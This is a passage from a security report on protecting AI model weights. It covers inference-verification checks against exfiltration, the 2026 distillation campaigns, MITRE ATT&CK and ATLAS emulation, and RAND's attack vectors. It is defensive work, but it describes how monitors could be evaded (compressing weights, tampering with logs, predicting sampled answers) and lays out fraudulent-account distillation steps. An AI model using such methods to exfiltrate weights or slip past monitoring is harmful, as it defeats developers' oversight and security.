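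These figures assume the weights can't be compressed. If a thief can compress them 16-fold, the theft takes about 12.5 days instead of 200, which leaves a security team much less time to stop it. The check still helps a lot, because without it the same thief would need only an hour and a half.

The computing needed to check answers seems manageable. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, though the server still has to recognise it. The server can also process a finished answer in one pass, which is faster than writing it token by token. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 in 100 and its introduction as 1 in 10,000. At a company that checks millions of tokens a day, a rate near 1 in 100 could produce so many false alerts that staff stop reading them.

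The protection works only if the attacker cannot tamper with the verification server, alter the logs, predict which answers will be checked, or influence the random numbers. An attacker skilled enough to take over the inference servers might manage some of this. If the company gives penetration testers control of one inference server, they can check most of these conditions directly, for example by trying to change a log entry or find out which answers the verification server has picked. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft tokens for the large one. Some versions of it would weaken the protection.

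### Recovering parameters and copying behaviour

Model extraction requires no access to a server. Some researchers have tried to recover a model's exact parameters from its answers, and others have tried to copy its behavior.

Someone with only API access can recover the exact weights of simple models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2016 for logistic classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability. If the API returns exact probabilities, each answer gives one equation in the unknown weights. A classifier with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, one weight per input plus a constant, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them.

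This doesn't carry over to a model with billions of parameters in many layers. In 2024, however, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of such a model exactly. That layer turns the model's internal result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The internal result contains far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the scores can't vary independently, and their pattern reveals the layer. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Both attacks use the detailed scores behind an answer, so any test of the public API should include a quick check of which scores it returns and whether any setting reveals more than the company intended.

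An attacker can copy a model's behaviour using only its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a model without permission is a form of model extraction. According to Brown and colleagues, the resulting models usually perform significantly worse than the original. That may not matter much to a competitor that already has a good model and wants to improve it at a few tasks, such as coding.

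### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives that report's figures for Alibaba, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds a figure for DeepSeek.

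| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | No figure |

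The accounts in the February report averaged about 700 exchanges each, while those attributed to Alibaba averaged about 43,000. An alarm for unusually busy accounts could catch the Alibaba accounts but might miss the February ones, which defenders have to detect by noticing that many low-volume accounts belong together. Anthropic says it linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. According to Exame, the Alibaba accounts all used one fixed prompt to draw out the model's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to treat them as a single operation.

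Other campaigns were harder to spot. The February report describes resellers that spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek later passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its responses as training data. A detector that looks for repetitive prompts would find few in such traffic, because real people wrote the questions.

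Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic presents this case as an early detection, but the campaign still totaled 13 million exchanges.

These volumes also make one scenario for weight theft seem more plausible. In the text-only case of Brown and colleagues' estimate, the attacker's accounts receive 2 million pages a day. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

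OpenAI's accusations are less specific. In a February memo to a US House committee, it said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid the origin of their requests. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees also wrote code to collect answers automatically. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. Even less public information is available about Google's accusations. Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee on China, lists Google and xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation, and cites a report by Google's threat intelligence group.

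The broadest claim comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. It names six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

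China rejects the accusations. It has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo.

The accusations themselves also call for some caution. Anthropic's attributions rest mostly on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect, although it says that industry partners corroborated some of them. The company also uses the February findings to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The agencies' advisory includes GPT-5 in a list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5's release that August. The list may include sources for later versions of V3,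 but as written it can't be right about R1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work therefore has much weaker support than the claim that large-scale copying took place.

Several companies report that competitors query their models in bulk through disguised accounts, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the scale. These reports are enough for a company deciding what to test.

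### What a test can measure

Security teams have no agreed specification for testing defenses against either kind of theft. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible improvements to AI security, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses a conflict of interest: three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies. For now, each company has to choose its own measures and explain them in its report.

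To test exfiltration safely, a company can create a dummy file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, and protect it the same way. The testers then try to send it to an outside machine that the company controls, much like the drills in RAND's SL4 benchmark. They should record how many bytes had left when the first alarm went off, and how many more left before someone stopped the transfer.

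Suppose the testers send data at 1 megabyte per second and the defenders cut the connection after six hours. The testers will have sent 21.6 gigabytes, which is about 2 per cent of a one-terabyte model but more than a third of a copy compressed 16-fold to 62.5 gigabytes. A report that gives only the first percentage could present the result as a success for the defenders. If the alarm goes off on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, a real thief sending at the same rate would have the whole compressed model by Saturday.

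The testers should then repeat the transfer at lower rates until nobody notices. Dividing the compressed size by the highest unnoticed rate gives the time a patient thief would need. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that a theft lasting months or years may yield a model that is no longer valuable. If the theft would take longer than the company expects the model to stay competitive, the outbound limit is probably low enough.

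A company learns little about very slow theft from a short test. If the defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing a transfer on any given day, a week-long test will end without an alarm about 93 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the figure is over 99 per cent. Yet in Brown and colleagues' text-only case, theft usually fails at the higher detection rate and usually works at the lower one. To tell the two rates apart, a company would have to run many small transfers over a long period.

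For an extraction test, the company gives the testers an open model to train, a fixed number of queries, a fixed budget and ordinary customer accounts. The staff who look for abuse shouldn't know which accounts these are. The testers collect answers from the company's model, train the open model to copy it, and compare the two on questions they didn't use in training.

Testers should measure how often the two models give the same answer, as well as each model's score. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that distilled products can appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". Two models that each get 70 per cent of an exam right may both be right on as little as 40 per cent of the questions. Testers also need to measure agreement before training as a control, because the open model could already do many of the tasks. If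 it agreed with the original on 60 per cent of questions before training and 68 per cent afterwards, the queries added eight percentage points.

Exame, citing Fortune, reports that Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 150,000 queries would cost $7,500 and 16 million would cost $800,000, excluding the prompts. The companies accused of distillation probably paid less. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Any company that serves a large model can therefore afford a test as large as the smallest campaign in the table, and the cost is also within the budget of RAND's OC2 attacker.

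The last measure is the number of queries the testers make before the company notices. They should record when it first restricts an account and how many of their other accounts it finds as a result. Running the test once with a few busy accounts and once with many quiet ones would show whether the company can detect both patterns in Anthropic's reports. The company should also count how many customers it flags by mistake. This matters more if it follows the agencies' advice to alter its responses subtly when it suspects distillation, since those customers would get worse answers without knowing why. If the company alters its answers, the testers can train one copy on altered answers and another on normal ones, and compare the two.

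Good results at this scale wouldn't show that the company could stop a campaign a thousand times larger. A test of the API also can't cover every source of training data. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations with the models, held through legitimate accounts. The company would see only normal customers asking questions for their own purposes, and the copying would happen later, on someone else's machines.

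## Whether attacker emulation covers AI-specific threats

Attacker emulation covers break-ins well, but it usually leaves out model extraction unless someone adds a scenario for it. It can also imitate only attackers whose methods are public.

### How an emulation is built

The testers first choose an attacker to imitate, usually from reports of recent break-ins at similar companies. For the company in the earlier example, which serves one model through LiteLLM, Ray and SGLang, the people who attacked Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy would be a sensible choice. The testers look up these attackers' methods in a public catalogue and list them in the order they were used. The plan would have five steps: run a program through the gateway, search the machine for stored keys, use the server's own cloud identity, open the password store, and send the results out inside a normal-looking reply.

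The testers then carry out each step on the company's systems with harmless versions of the attackers' tools. They record a step as blocked if it fails, detected if it works but sets off an alarm, and missed if it works and nobody notices. If the gateway blocks the first step, the testers usually ask for the access they would have gained and carry on, so that they can also test the defences behind the gateway.

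Suppose the results, in order, are blocked, missed, missed, detected and missed. The company learns that if these attackers got past the gateway, it would notice them only at the password store, and it knows which alarms to add. But it learns nothing about the SGLang servers that accept commands without a key. The real attackers reached only a decoy with nothing behind it, so the plan ends there because nobody knows what they would have done next.

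### The two catalogues

Most testers take their techniques from ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. ATT&CK divides an attack into tactics (aims such as getting in or stealing credentials) and techniques (ways of achieving them). It also records which techniques known groups have used, so testers can plan a test around a particular group. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 groups in the company-network section of version 20, dated October 2026. The new version adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. Because AI was the attackers' tool in that campaign, it doesn't help much with testing a company whose AI is the target.

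MITRE has a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. It has the same structure as ATT&CK but is smaller and changes faster. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 84 two months later, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year, according to MITRE. Much of the new ATLAS material concerns AI agents, which take actions with little human oversight, so coverage of model servers may not have grown as fast as the catalogue overall.

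Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has also had a grade for the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. A company with a small budget can start with the realized techniques.

Model extraction is in that group. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* defines it as training an imitation on a model's collected answers. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of MITRE's catalogue, lists the entry as "realized" and gives three mitigations: limiting queries, logging use of the model and making its outputs less precise. The parent entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, also covers attacks that recover private training data from a model's answers. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* covers both stealing the stored model and extracting a copy, since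 either gives the thief unlimited use without paying the owner.

The extraction entry is narrower than its name suggests, since it describes distillation and so excludes the exact recovery of a model's final layer by Carlini and colleagues. It lists the motive as avoiding charges for each query, but the Chinese companies are accused of collecting training data for competing products. These motives call for different tests, because someone who wants free answers would copy whatever they use most, while a competitor would concentrate on the few skills its own model lacks. Testers should therefore take the attacker's aims from incident reports and use the catalogue only for the technique.

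### Tools that run the techniques

Software can now run much of an ATT&CK-based emulation. Atomic Red Team is an open-source collection of small tests, each reproducing one technique. Red Canary (2026), the company behind it, announced a simpler way to connect these tests to language models, so a model can help defenders choose and run them. MITRE's own tool, Caldera, runs multiple techniques in sequence.

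ATLAS has much less emulation material. According to Cunningham and Dotter, its first emulation playbooks cover prompt injection against company chatbots. In May 2026, MITRE still planned to publish the code and write plugins for Caldera. These playbooks are useful to a company with a chatbot, but they don't test the protection of model weights unless the injected prompt makes a server run code.

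For model extraction, RAND points to Counterfit, an open-source tool from Microsoft that queries a model and builds a working imitation of it. Software for copying models this way has existed for years, but testers would still have to arrange the accounts, payments and changing network addresses that a real campaign needs.

Automated tools also encourage companies to report coverage as a percentage, which can mislead. An attacker can carry out most techniques in several ways, and a tool may test only one. An alarm that goes off when testers read a key from a file may not go off when an attacker reads the same key from a program's memory, though a tally by technique could count both as covered. Sundar (2026), at MITRE, points to a case study of the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid gaps of this sort. MITRE's *Blog Posts* describes two measures,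 implementation coverage and detection quality, meant to show how deep and effective a company's detection is, which a tally of techniques can't do. A company that receives an emulation report should ask which version of each technique the testers ran.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights uses neither catalogue as its structure, though RAND acknowledges that both influenced it. It wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights and to spare readers from outside the security industry a lot of extra terminology. Its own list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

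| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the company hasn't patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A forgotten copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model distillation |
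| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Side channels |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the office |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A compromised supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

ATT&CK organises attacks by the stages of an intrusion, whereas RAND's list gives 38 ways someone might get hold of a single asset. This makes RAND's list a good checklist for seeing which attacks a company's whole testing programme has tried. Twelve of the 38 involve physical access or human intelligence, up to armed break-in and military takeover, and no emulation software can run those.

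RAND also used a looser standard of evidence than a catalogue of observed attacks normally would. It looked for a successful real attack of each kind. Where it found none, it still included the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several said they knew of secret cases. It included several of the AI-specific attacks under the first exception and a few methods used by states under the second.

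RAND then had experts rate how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They rated eight as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and insiders can defer those eight. The experts agreed that the AI-specific ratings were very uncertain. Their opinions on recovering a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The campaigns reported in 2026 make it much less doubtful that someone would copy a model's behaviour on a large scale, but they don't show whether an attacker could recover a large model's actual weights.

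RAND's list is about model theft, so it leaves out poisoning of training data and most tampering with a model, which damage the model without stealing it.

### What each kind of test covers

The table rates how well three kinds of test cover six threats. The ratings are judgements based on the catalogues' contents, and they assume that testers follow the catalogues without adding scenarios. Model red-teaming here means searching for harmful answers.

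| Threat | ATT&CK-based emulation | ATLAS-based emulation | Model red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to weight storage | Yes: standard techniques cover the whole route | Partly: it names the target but relies on ATT&CK for the method | No: the testers see only answers |
| Theft by an insider | Partly: misuse of an account, but not recruitment | Partly: the same, aimed at models | No: the testers have no staff access |
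| Compromised serving software | Partly: general techniques, seldom aimed at inference servers | Yes: it has techniques and cases for AI software | Rarely: only if a prompt makes a server run code |
| Extraction by query | No: nobody breaks in | Partly: it has an entry, but the testers must write the scenario | No: the testers don't train a copy |
| Side channels | Hardly: most need laboratory work | Hardly: the same | No: the testers read answers, not signals |
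| Tampering with weights | Partly: it shows who can change the file | Yes: it also covers changes to the model itself | Partly: the testers may notice odd behaviour |

An intruder can break into weight storage much as they would any other file server, using ordinary ATT&CK techniques to steal credentials, move between machines and copy data out. In ATLAS, MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* covers gathering models and datasets before a theft. For the theft itself, PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via Cyber Means* reproduces an ATLAS entry that refers readers to ATT&CK. Red-teaming a model, even for months, might not reveal where its weights are stored.

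**Theft by an insider.** Both catalogues include the use of valid accounts, which AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* lists among the ATLAS techniques. Testers can therefore log in as an engineer and try to copy a checkpoint. This is a fair test of the alarms, but a hard one, because engineers may also copy checkpoints as part of their job. It doesn't cover how an outsider might get an insider to steal. RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired as separate vectors. Its SL4 benchmark includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, which come closer to covering these vectors. RAND's experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk, so a company shouldn't rely on the account test alone.

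ATT&CK covers attacks on model-serving software only through general techniques, such as attacking public-facing applications and software suppliers. An emulation plan copied from a known group will usually target the email servers and remote-access products that the group is known for attacking, and may leave out serving software such as SGLang. ATLAS covers this threat better because its case studies involve AI software. Those RAND cites include a malicious package that got into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and an attack on MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into code and ran it. A crafted question gave the attacker access to MathGPT's stored settings. This kind of attack is the only one in which a model red-teamer, who works only with prompts, might find a way into the server.

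**Side channels.** In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secret data from a by-product of computing, such as timing, power use or radio emissions. Many of RAND's experts thought it infeasible to steal a full set of weights this way because so little data leaks per second, but an attacker could steal the much smaller key that decrypts them. Testing for this usually takes specialist equipment and a copy of the hardware, so it belongs in a separate laboratory study. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes constant inference time, so that response time reveals nothing, but testers looking for harmful answers have no reason to measure it.

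**Tampering with weights.** An ATT&CK-based test can show who is able to overwrite a weight file. Testers using the ATLAS techniques for manipulating models and poisoning training data would also load an altered model to see whether anything checks it before it serves customers. Model red-teamers might notice that a model had started behaving strangely, but they would probably miss a change that appears only when the input contains a secret phrase. RAND gives one reason to include tampering in a test of weight security. If a company uses a model to spot malicious traffic, an attacker who alters that model could get the rest of the attack past it.

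### Theft without a break-in

People in the field often say that standard emulation misses extraction because the attacker uses legitimate access and no intrusion occurs. The ATLAS entry for this step, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Inference API Access*, supports the premise about access by describing an attacker with "legitimate access to the inference API".

The usual scoring also doesn't suit distillation attacks. An emulation marks a step as missed if it works and raises no alarm, but a normal customer query should also work without raising an alarm. Defenders need to detect a pattern across many queries and often many accounts. In many companies, the staff who look for such patterns work on fraud or misuse, while the emulation involves only the security team. The testers could therefore complete a thorough exercise without involving the staff responsible for catching a distillation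 campaign.

"Legitimate access" is too generous a description of the real campaigns, though. According to Anthropic, they used fraudulent accounts, shared payment methods and resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones. Each of these breaks the provider's rules and leaves evidence, some of it before the first query. The attacker doesn't break into a server, but still takes a series of steps that defenders could block or detect.

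A company can therefore write an API-abuse scenario and add it to the emulation. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a similar exercise from 2020, in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided on requests for cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. They never touched the code, and the case is now an ATLAS entry. It shows that extraction can fit into an ordinary red-team exercise, and that an attacker may want the copy only as practice for a further attack. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* describes a similar risk for models that many companies share, where an attacker can look for weaknesses through the API and then use them against other applications built on the same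 model. The Microsoft case doesn't show that a red team could extract a large language model, which is far harder to copy than a model that makes one kind of decision.

For the company in the example, the scenario might go like this:

| Step by the testers | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Open 50 accounts under invented names | How many the sign-up checks refuse |
| Pay for ten of them with one card | Whether anyone links the ten |
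| Send similar questions from all 50 at a low rate | Whether anyone notices the pattern, and after how many queries |
| Replace each banned account with a new one | Whether the ban stops the person or only the account |
| Move all the traffic to a new model on its launch day | Whether anyone notices the sudden shift |

MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework (F3), a catalogue of fraud methods, could supply more of the account and payment steps. The testers don't need to train a copy of the model, because the extraction test in the previous section already measures how good a copy would be. They can send short, cheap questions and spend the budget on the accounts.

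The common claim is right about an emulation bought as a standard product, but the gap comes from the choice of scenario, and a company can close much of it, though not all. Gekker and colleagues include distillation among the AI risks that don't fit existing audit procedures, and they write that reliable tools don't yet exist for many AI-specific attacks. They also list AI-specific targets that traditional red teams may overlook: serving infrastructure, machine-learning pipelines, access to training data and checkpoints, and internal AI tools that an intruder could take over. Extraction by query isn't on that list, although elsewhere they call it an open problem even for weights locked inside tamper-proof hardware. A company could follow their red-teaming advice closely and still leave out extraction by query, so the contract should name it.

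### How capable an attacker testers can imitate

A test plan can cover the right scenarios and still emulate the wrong attacker. Gekker and colleagues write that companies can buy tests that simulate OC3 and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. The OC5 limit follows almost directly from RAND's definition, which describes attackers with resources no commercial team could match.

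Emulation based on a catalogue of known attacks is also likely to miss a state's best operations, because it reproduces only those that somebody caught and described. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Gekker and colleagues propose giving the testers what such an attacker would have obtained, rather than waiting for them to obtain it:

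| What the attacker might do | What the company gives the testers |
|---|---|
| Recruit or blackmail an employee | An insider's credentials |
| Use a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker | The network access that such a flaw would provide |
| Study the system for years | Full knowledge of the design and code |
| Get someone into the building | Physical access to the site |

In the example, the company would give the testers an engineer's account, the system's design documents and, on the first morning, control of one SGLang server, as though they had found an unknown flaw in the software. They would then try to get the complete weights out of the network before anyone stopped them. The company would spend its money on the part of the attack it can learn most from, rather than on months of searching for a new flaw in SGLang.

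The specification would also state the budget, in person-years of expert work and in money for the operation. Without these figures, a company could hire two people for two weeks and call the result elite red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues also want the specification to define permissions covering malware, deception of employees, physical entry and real or simulated recruitment of insiders, and to define when testers may work without the security team's knowledge. They ask for repair deadlines too, and for rules on weaknesses that testers find but can't exploit in the time available, since a state might soon exploit a flaw that a small team couldn't in two weeks.

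RAND's SL3 benchmark from 2024 already calls for an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and tests of insider threats. Its SL4 benchmark adds experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. The 2026 proposal would set out the team, resources and permissions separately for each class of attacker. If two companies then said they had tested against OC4, a reader could expect the tests to be roughly comparable.

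When testers start from a server they already control, the report should state the limits of the test. If they get the weights from there, the company has a serious problem, however unlikely the first break-in was. If they fail, the company has learned that its inner defences held against this team for the length of the test. It still doesn't know how likely a state is to take over a server in the first place, or whether anyone would notice. The testers also can't use techniques known only to intelligence agencies, and RAND advises defenders to assume that the most capable attackers have some.

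Giving outside testers credentials and design documents is risky because anyone who stole their notes would have an excellent guide to the system. Gekker and colleagues say that a specification should cover how to share this material safely. They also suggest that governments run or support some of the tests, since government testers could draw on intelligence about what other states can do. That would help with the shortage of people who know how an OC5 operation works, which a single company is unlikely to fix by spending more.

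### Where the proposal came from

The ranking behind the proposal is based on input from a small number of people. Researchers from RAND and the red-teaming company Irregular invited 30 experts to early interviews and held five. At a workshop, 14 people, seven of them from industry, then rated possible projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take. To score cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided importance by effort, then divided the result by the number of existing projects plus one.

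Red-teaming specifications had the third-highest score. They appear second in the paper's published list because it omits the second-place project, on security assessments, which also made the top ten for importance. Red-teaming missed that top ten, with an average of 18 against about 35 for the tenth-placed project. A few high ratings can change these averages a lot, because the researchers converted a rating of 4 out of 5 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100. Adding one 5 to nine 4s would raise the average from 10 to 19. The experts also disagreed more about this project than about any of the other 19 for which the paper prints the spread of ratings. The count of existing projects could include only work visible from outside. Companies tend to keep their red-teaming methods private, so the count may have missed existing work and pushed the score up.

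The topic came from the workshop, but individual authors wrote the specification, drafting each chapter from their own knowledge. The statement that no commercial team can fully simulate OC5 is therefore an expert judgement, not a finding from the interviews.

Three authors work for Irregular, and two of them are co-founders who hold shares in it. The disclosure states that the recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND gave this disclosure to the independent reviewers who checked the paper. RAND's 2024 report doesn't provide fully independent support, because one of the co-founders, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote it, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

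The conflict of interest matters more for some claims than for others. A company that sells tests gains little by admitting that they can't imitate the strongest attackers, and the sizes in RAND's definitions support the admission. Giving testers a foothold is a sensible way to save money, whoever recommends it. Irregular stands to gain most from the advice to commission elite exercises with budgets measured in person-years, and the paper has no data on whether companies that bought such exercises lost fewer secrets. Gekker and colleagues themselves call for studies of whether security assessments find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same results, and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents.

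## How to set the interval between tests

The right interval between tests depends mostly on how quickly new flaws appear and how many each test finds. A simple model illustrates how the two combine. The model is not a published result and its figures are invented, but a company can substitute its own.

### A model of the interval

Suppose that flaws appear at random times, at a rate of L a year. Testers come every T years, and each test finds any given flaw with probability p. A new flaw waits T/2 on average for its first test. If the testers miss it, it waits another full interval for the next one. Finding a flaw takes 1/p tests on average, so

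mean time to discovery = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Multiplying this by L gives the average number of undiscovered flaws, just as the average number of people in a shop equals the arrival rate times the average length of a visit.

If a system gains 12 new flaws a year and each test has a 50 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, annual testing leaves 18 undiscovered flaws on average, and monthly testing leaves 1.5. Better testers can't fully make up for a long interval. Even if the annual test found every flaw, the system would contain six on average, because new ones would appear between tests.

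Monthly testing doesn't eliminate all flaws either. The average number rises from one just after a test to two just before the next, so the chance that the system contains at least one never falls below about 63 per cent. A company that tests every month still needs defences that work after a break-in.

Few companies can afford an expert test every month, but most can afford a weekly scan. Suppose the scan can detect only 70 per cent of flaws and finds each of those with probability 0.1 per scan. About 1.5 of the detectable flaws will be undiscovered at any time. If experts test for the other 30 per cent once a year, with p still at 0.5, another 5.4 flaws will be undiscovered, for a total of 6.9. Quarterly expert tests reduce the total to 2.9.

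Going from one expert test a year to four therefore removes about four flaws, while the eight extra tests needed to reach twelve a year remove only 0.9 more. Scanning daily instead of weekly would remove at most 1.3 flaws, and probably fewer, since a scanner that misses a flaw one day will usually miss it the next.

A flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. If repairs take R years on average, the number of open flaws rises by L × R:

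| Schedule | Undiscovered flaws | Open flaws, two-week repairs | Open flaws, 90-day repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual expert test | 18 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
| Monthly expert test | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Weekly scan, annual expert test | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Weekly scan, quarterly expert test | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

If a company tests monthly but takes 90 days to repair flaws, it already knows about most of its open flaws. It would gain more from hiring engineers to fix them than from hiring more testers.

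### Finding values for L and p

A company can estimate L from its own records of past findings and of how often it changes its serving software. Twelve a year may well be too low, since CERT/CC published seven flaws in SGLang alone within two weeks in July 2026. Those flaws had probably been in the code for some time, so a count over a full year would be a better guide than a count from one month.

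The number of published software flaws is also rising. Garrity (2026), of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that 45 per cent more CVEs (numbered public entries for such flaws) appeared in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. AI tools helped find some of them. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 per cent), which is close to the rate for all flaws. A company should expect more entries to check, but the ones found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous so far.

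To estimate p, a company can have two teams test the same system separately. Suppose the first team finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The first team's p is then about 4/8, or 0.5. If it found ten flaws at that rate, the system has about 20, and the two teams together have found 14 of them. This method overestimates p if both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

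### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that missing a flaw in one test doesn't change the chance of finding it in the next. In practice, a team that misses a flaw is likely to miss it again, because it uses the same tools and has the same gaps in its knowledge. If a fifth of new flaws are of a kind the team never finds, 2.4 of them build up every year. After three years of monthly tests, the system would contain about seven such flaws and only one or two others.

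The same assumption overstates the value of frequent, shallow tests. According to the formula, a company could replace its annual test with twelve monthly ones that each find about 5 per cent of flaws, and be no worse off. But some attacks take a tester two weeks to work out, and no number of two-day visits will find them. The company should keep at least one long test and change the team or its methods from time to time. Gekker and colleagues similarly want specifications for elite red-teaming to ensure that attack strategies vary from one exercise to the next.

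Counting flaws also treats them all as equally serious. For every 1,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, Garrity added only 14 flaws to VulnCheck's list of known exploited flaws. This ratio understates the eventual danger, since exploitation often comes months or years after publication, but most published flaws probably never matter to a given company. Severity scores don't solve this, because attackers can combine modest flaws, as Wiz's work on Triton showed. It is better to run the model only for flaws on a path to the weights.

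Many new flaws appear at once when a company replaces part of its system, which is a reason to test after such changes as well as on a schedule.

### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Google's estimate of the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figures mean attackers typically begin before the software's maker has released a patch. Attackers got in through exploits in 32 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, according to its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

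Garrity's figures look less alarming. Among 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had used 23.4 per cent of them on or before the day of publication, compared with nearly 29 per cent in 2025. The share in 2024 was 23.6 per cent, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

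Both sets of figures can be right, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero while barely moving the median. Google also counts from when the patch was released, while Garrity counts from when the CVE was published. Neither set covers the many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

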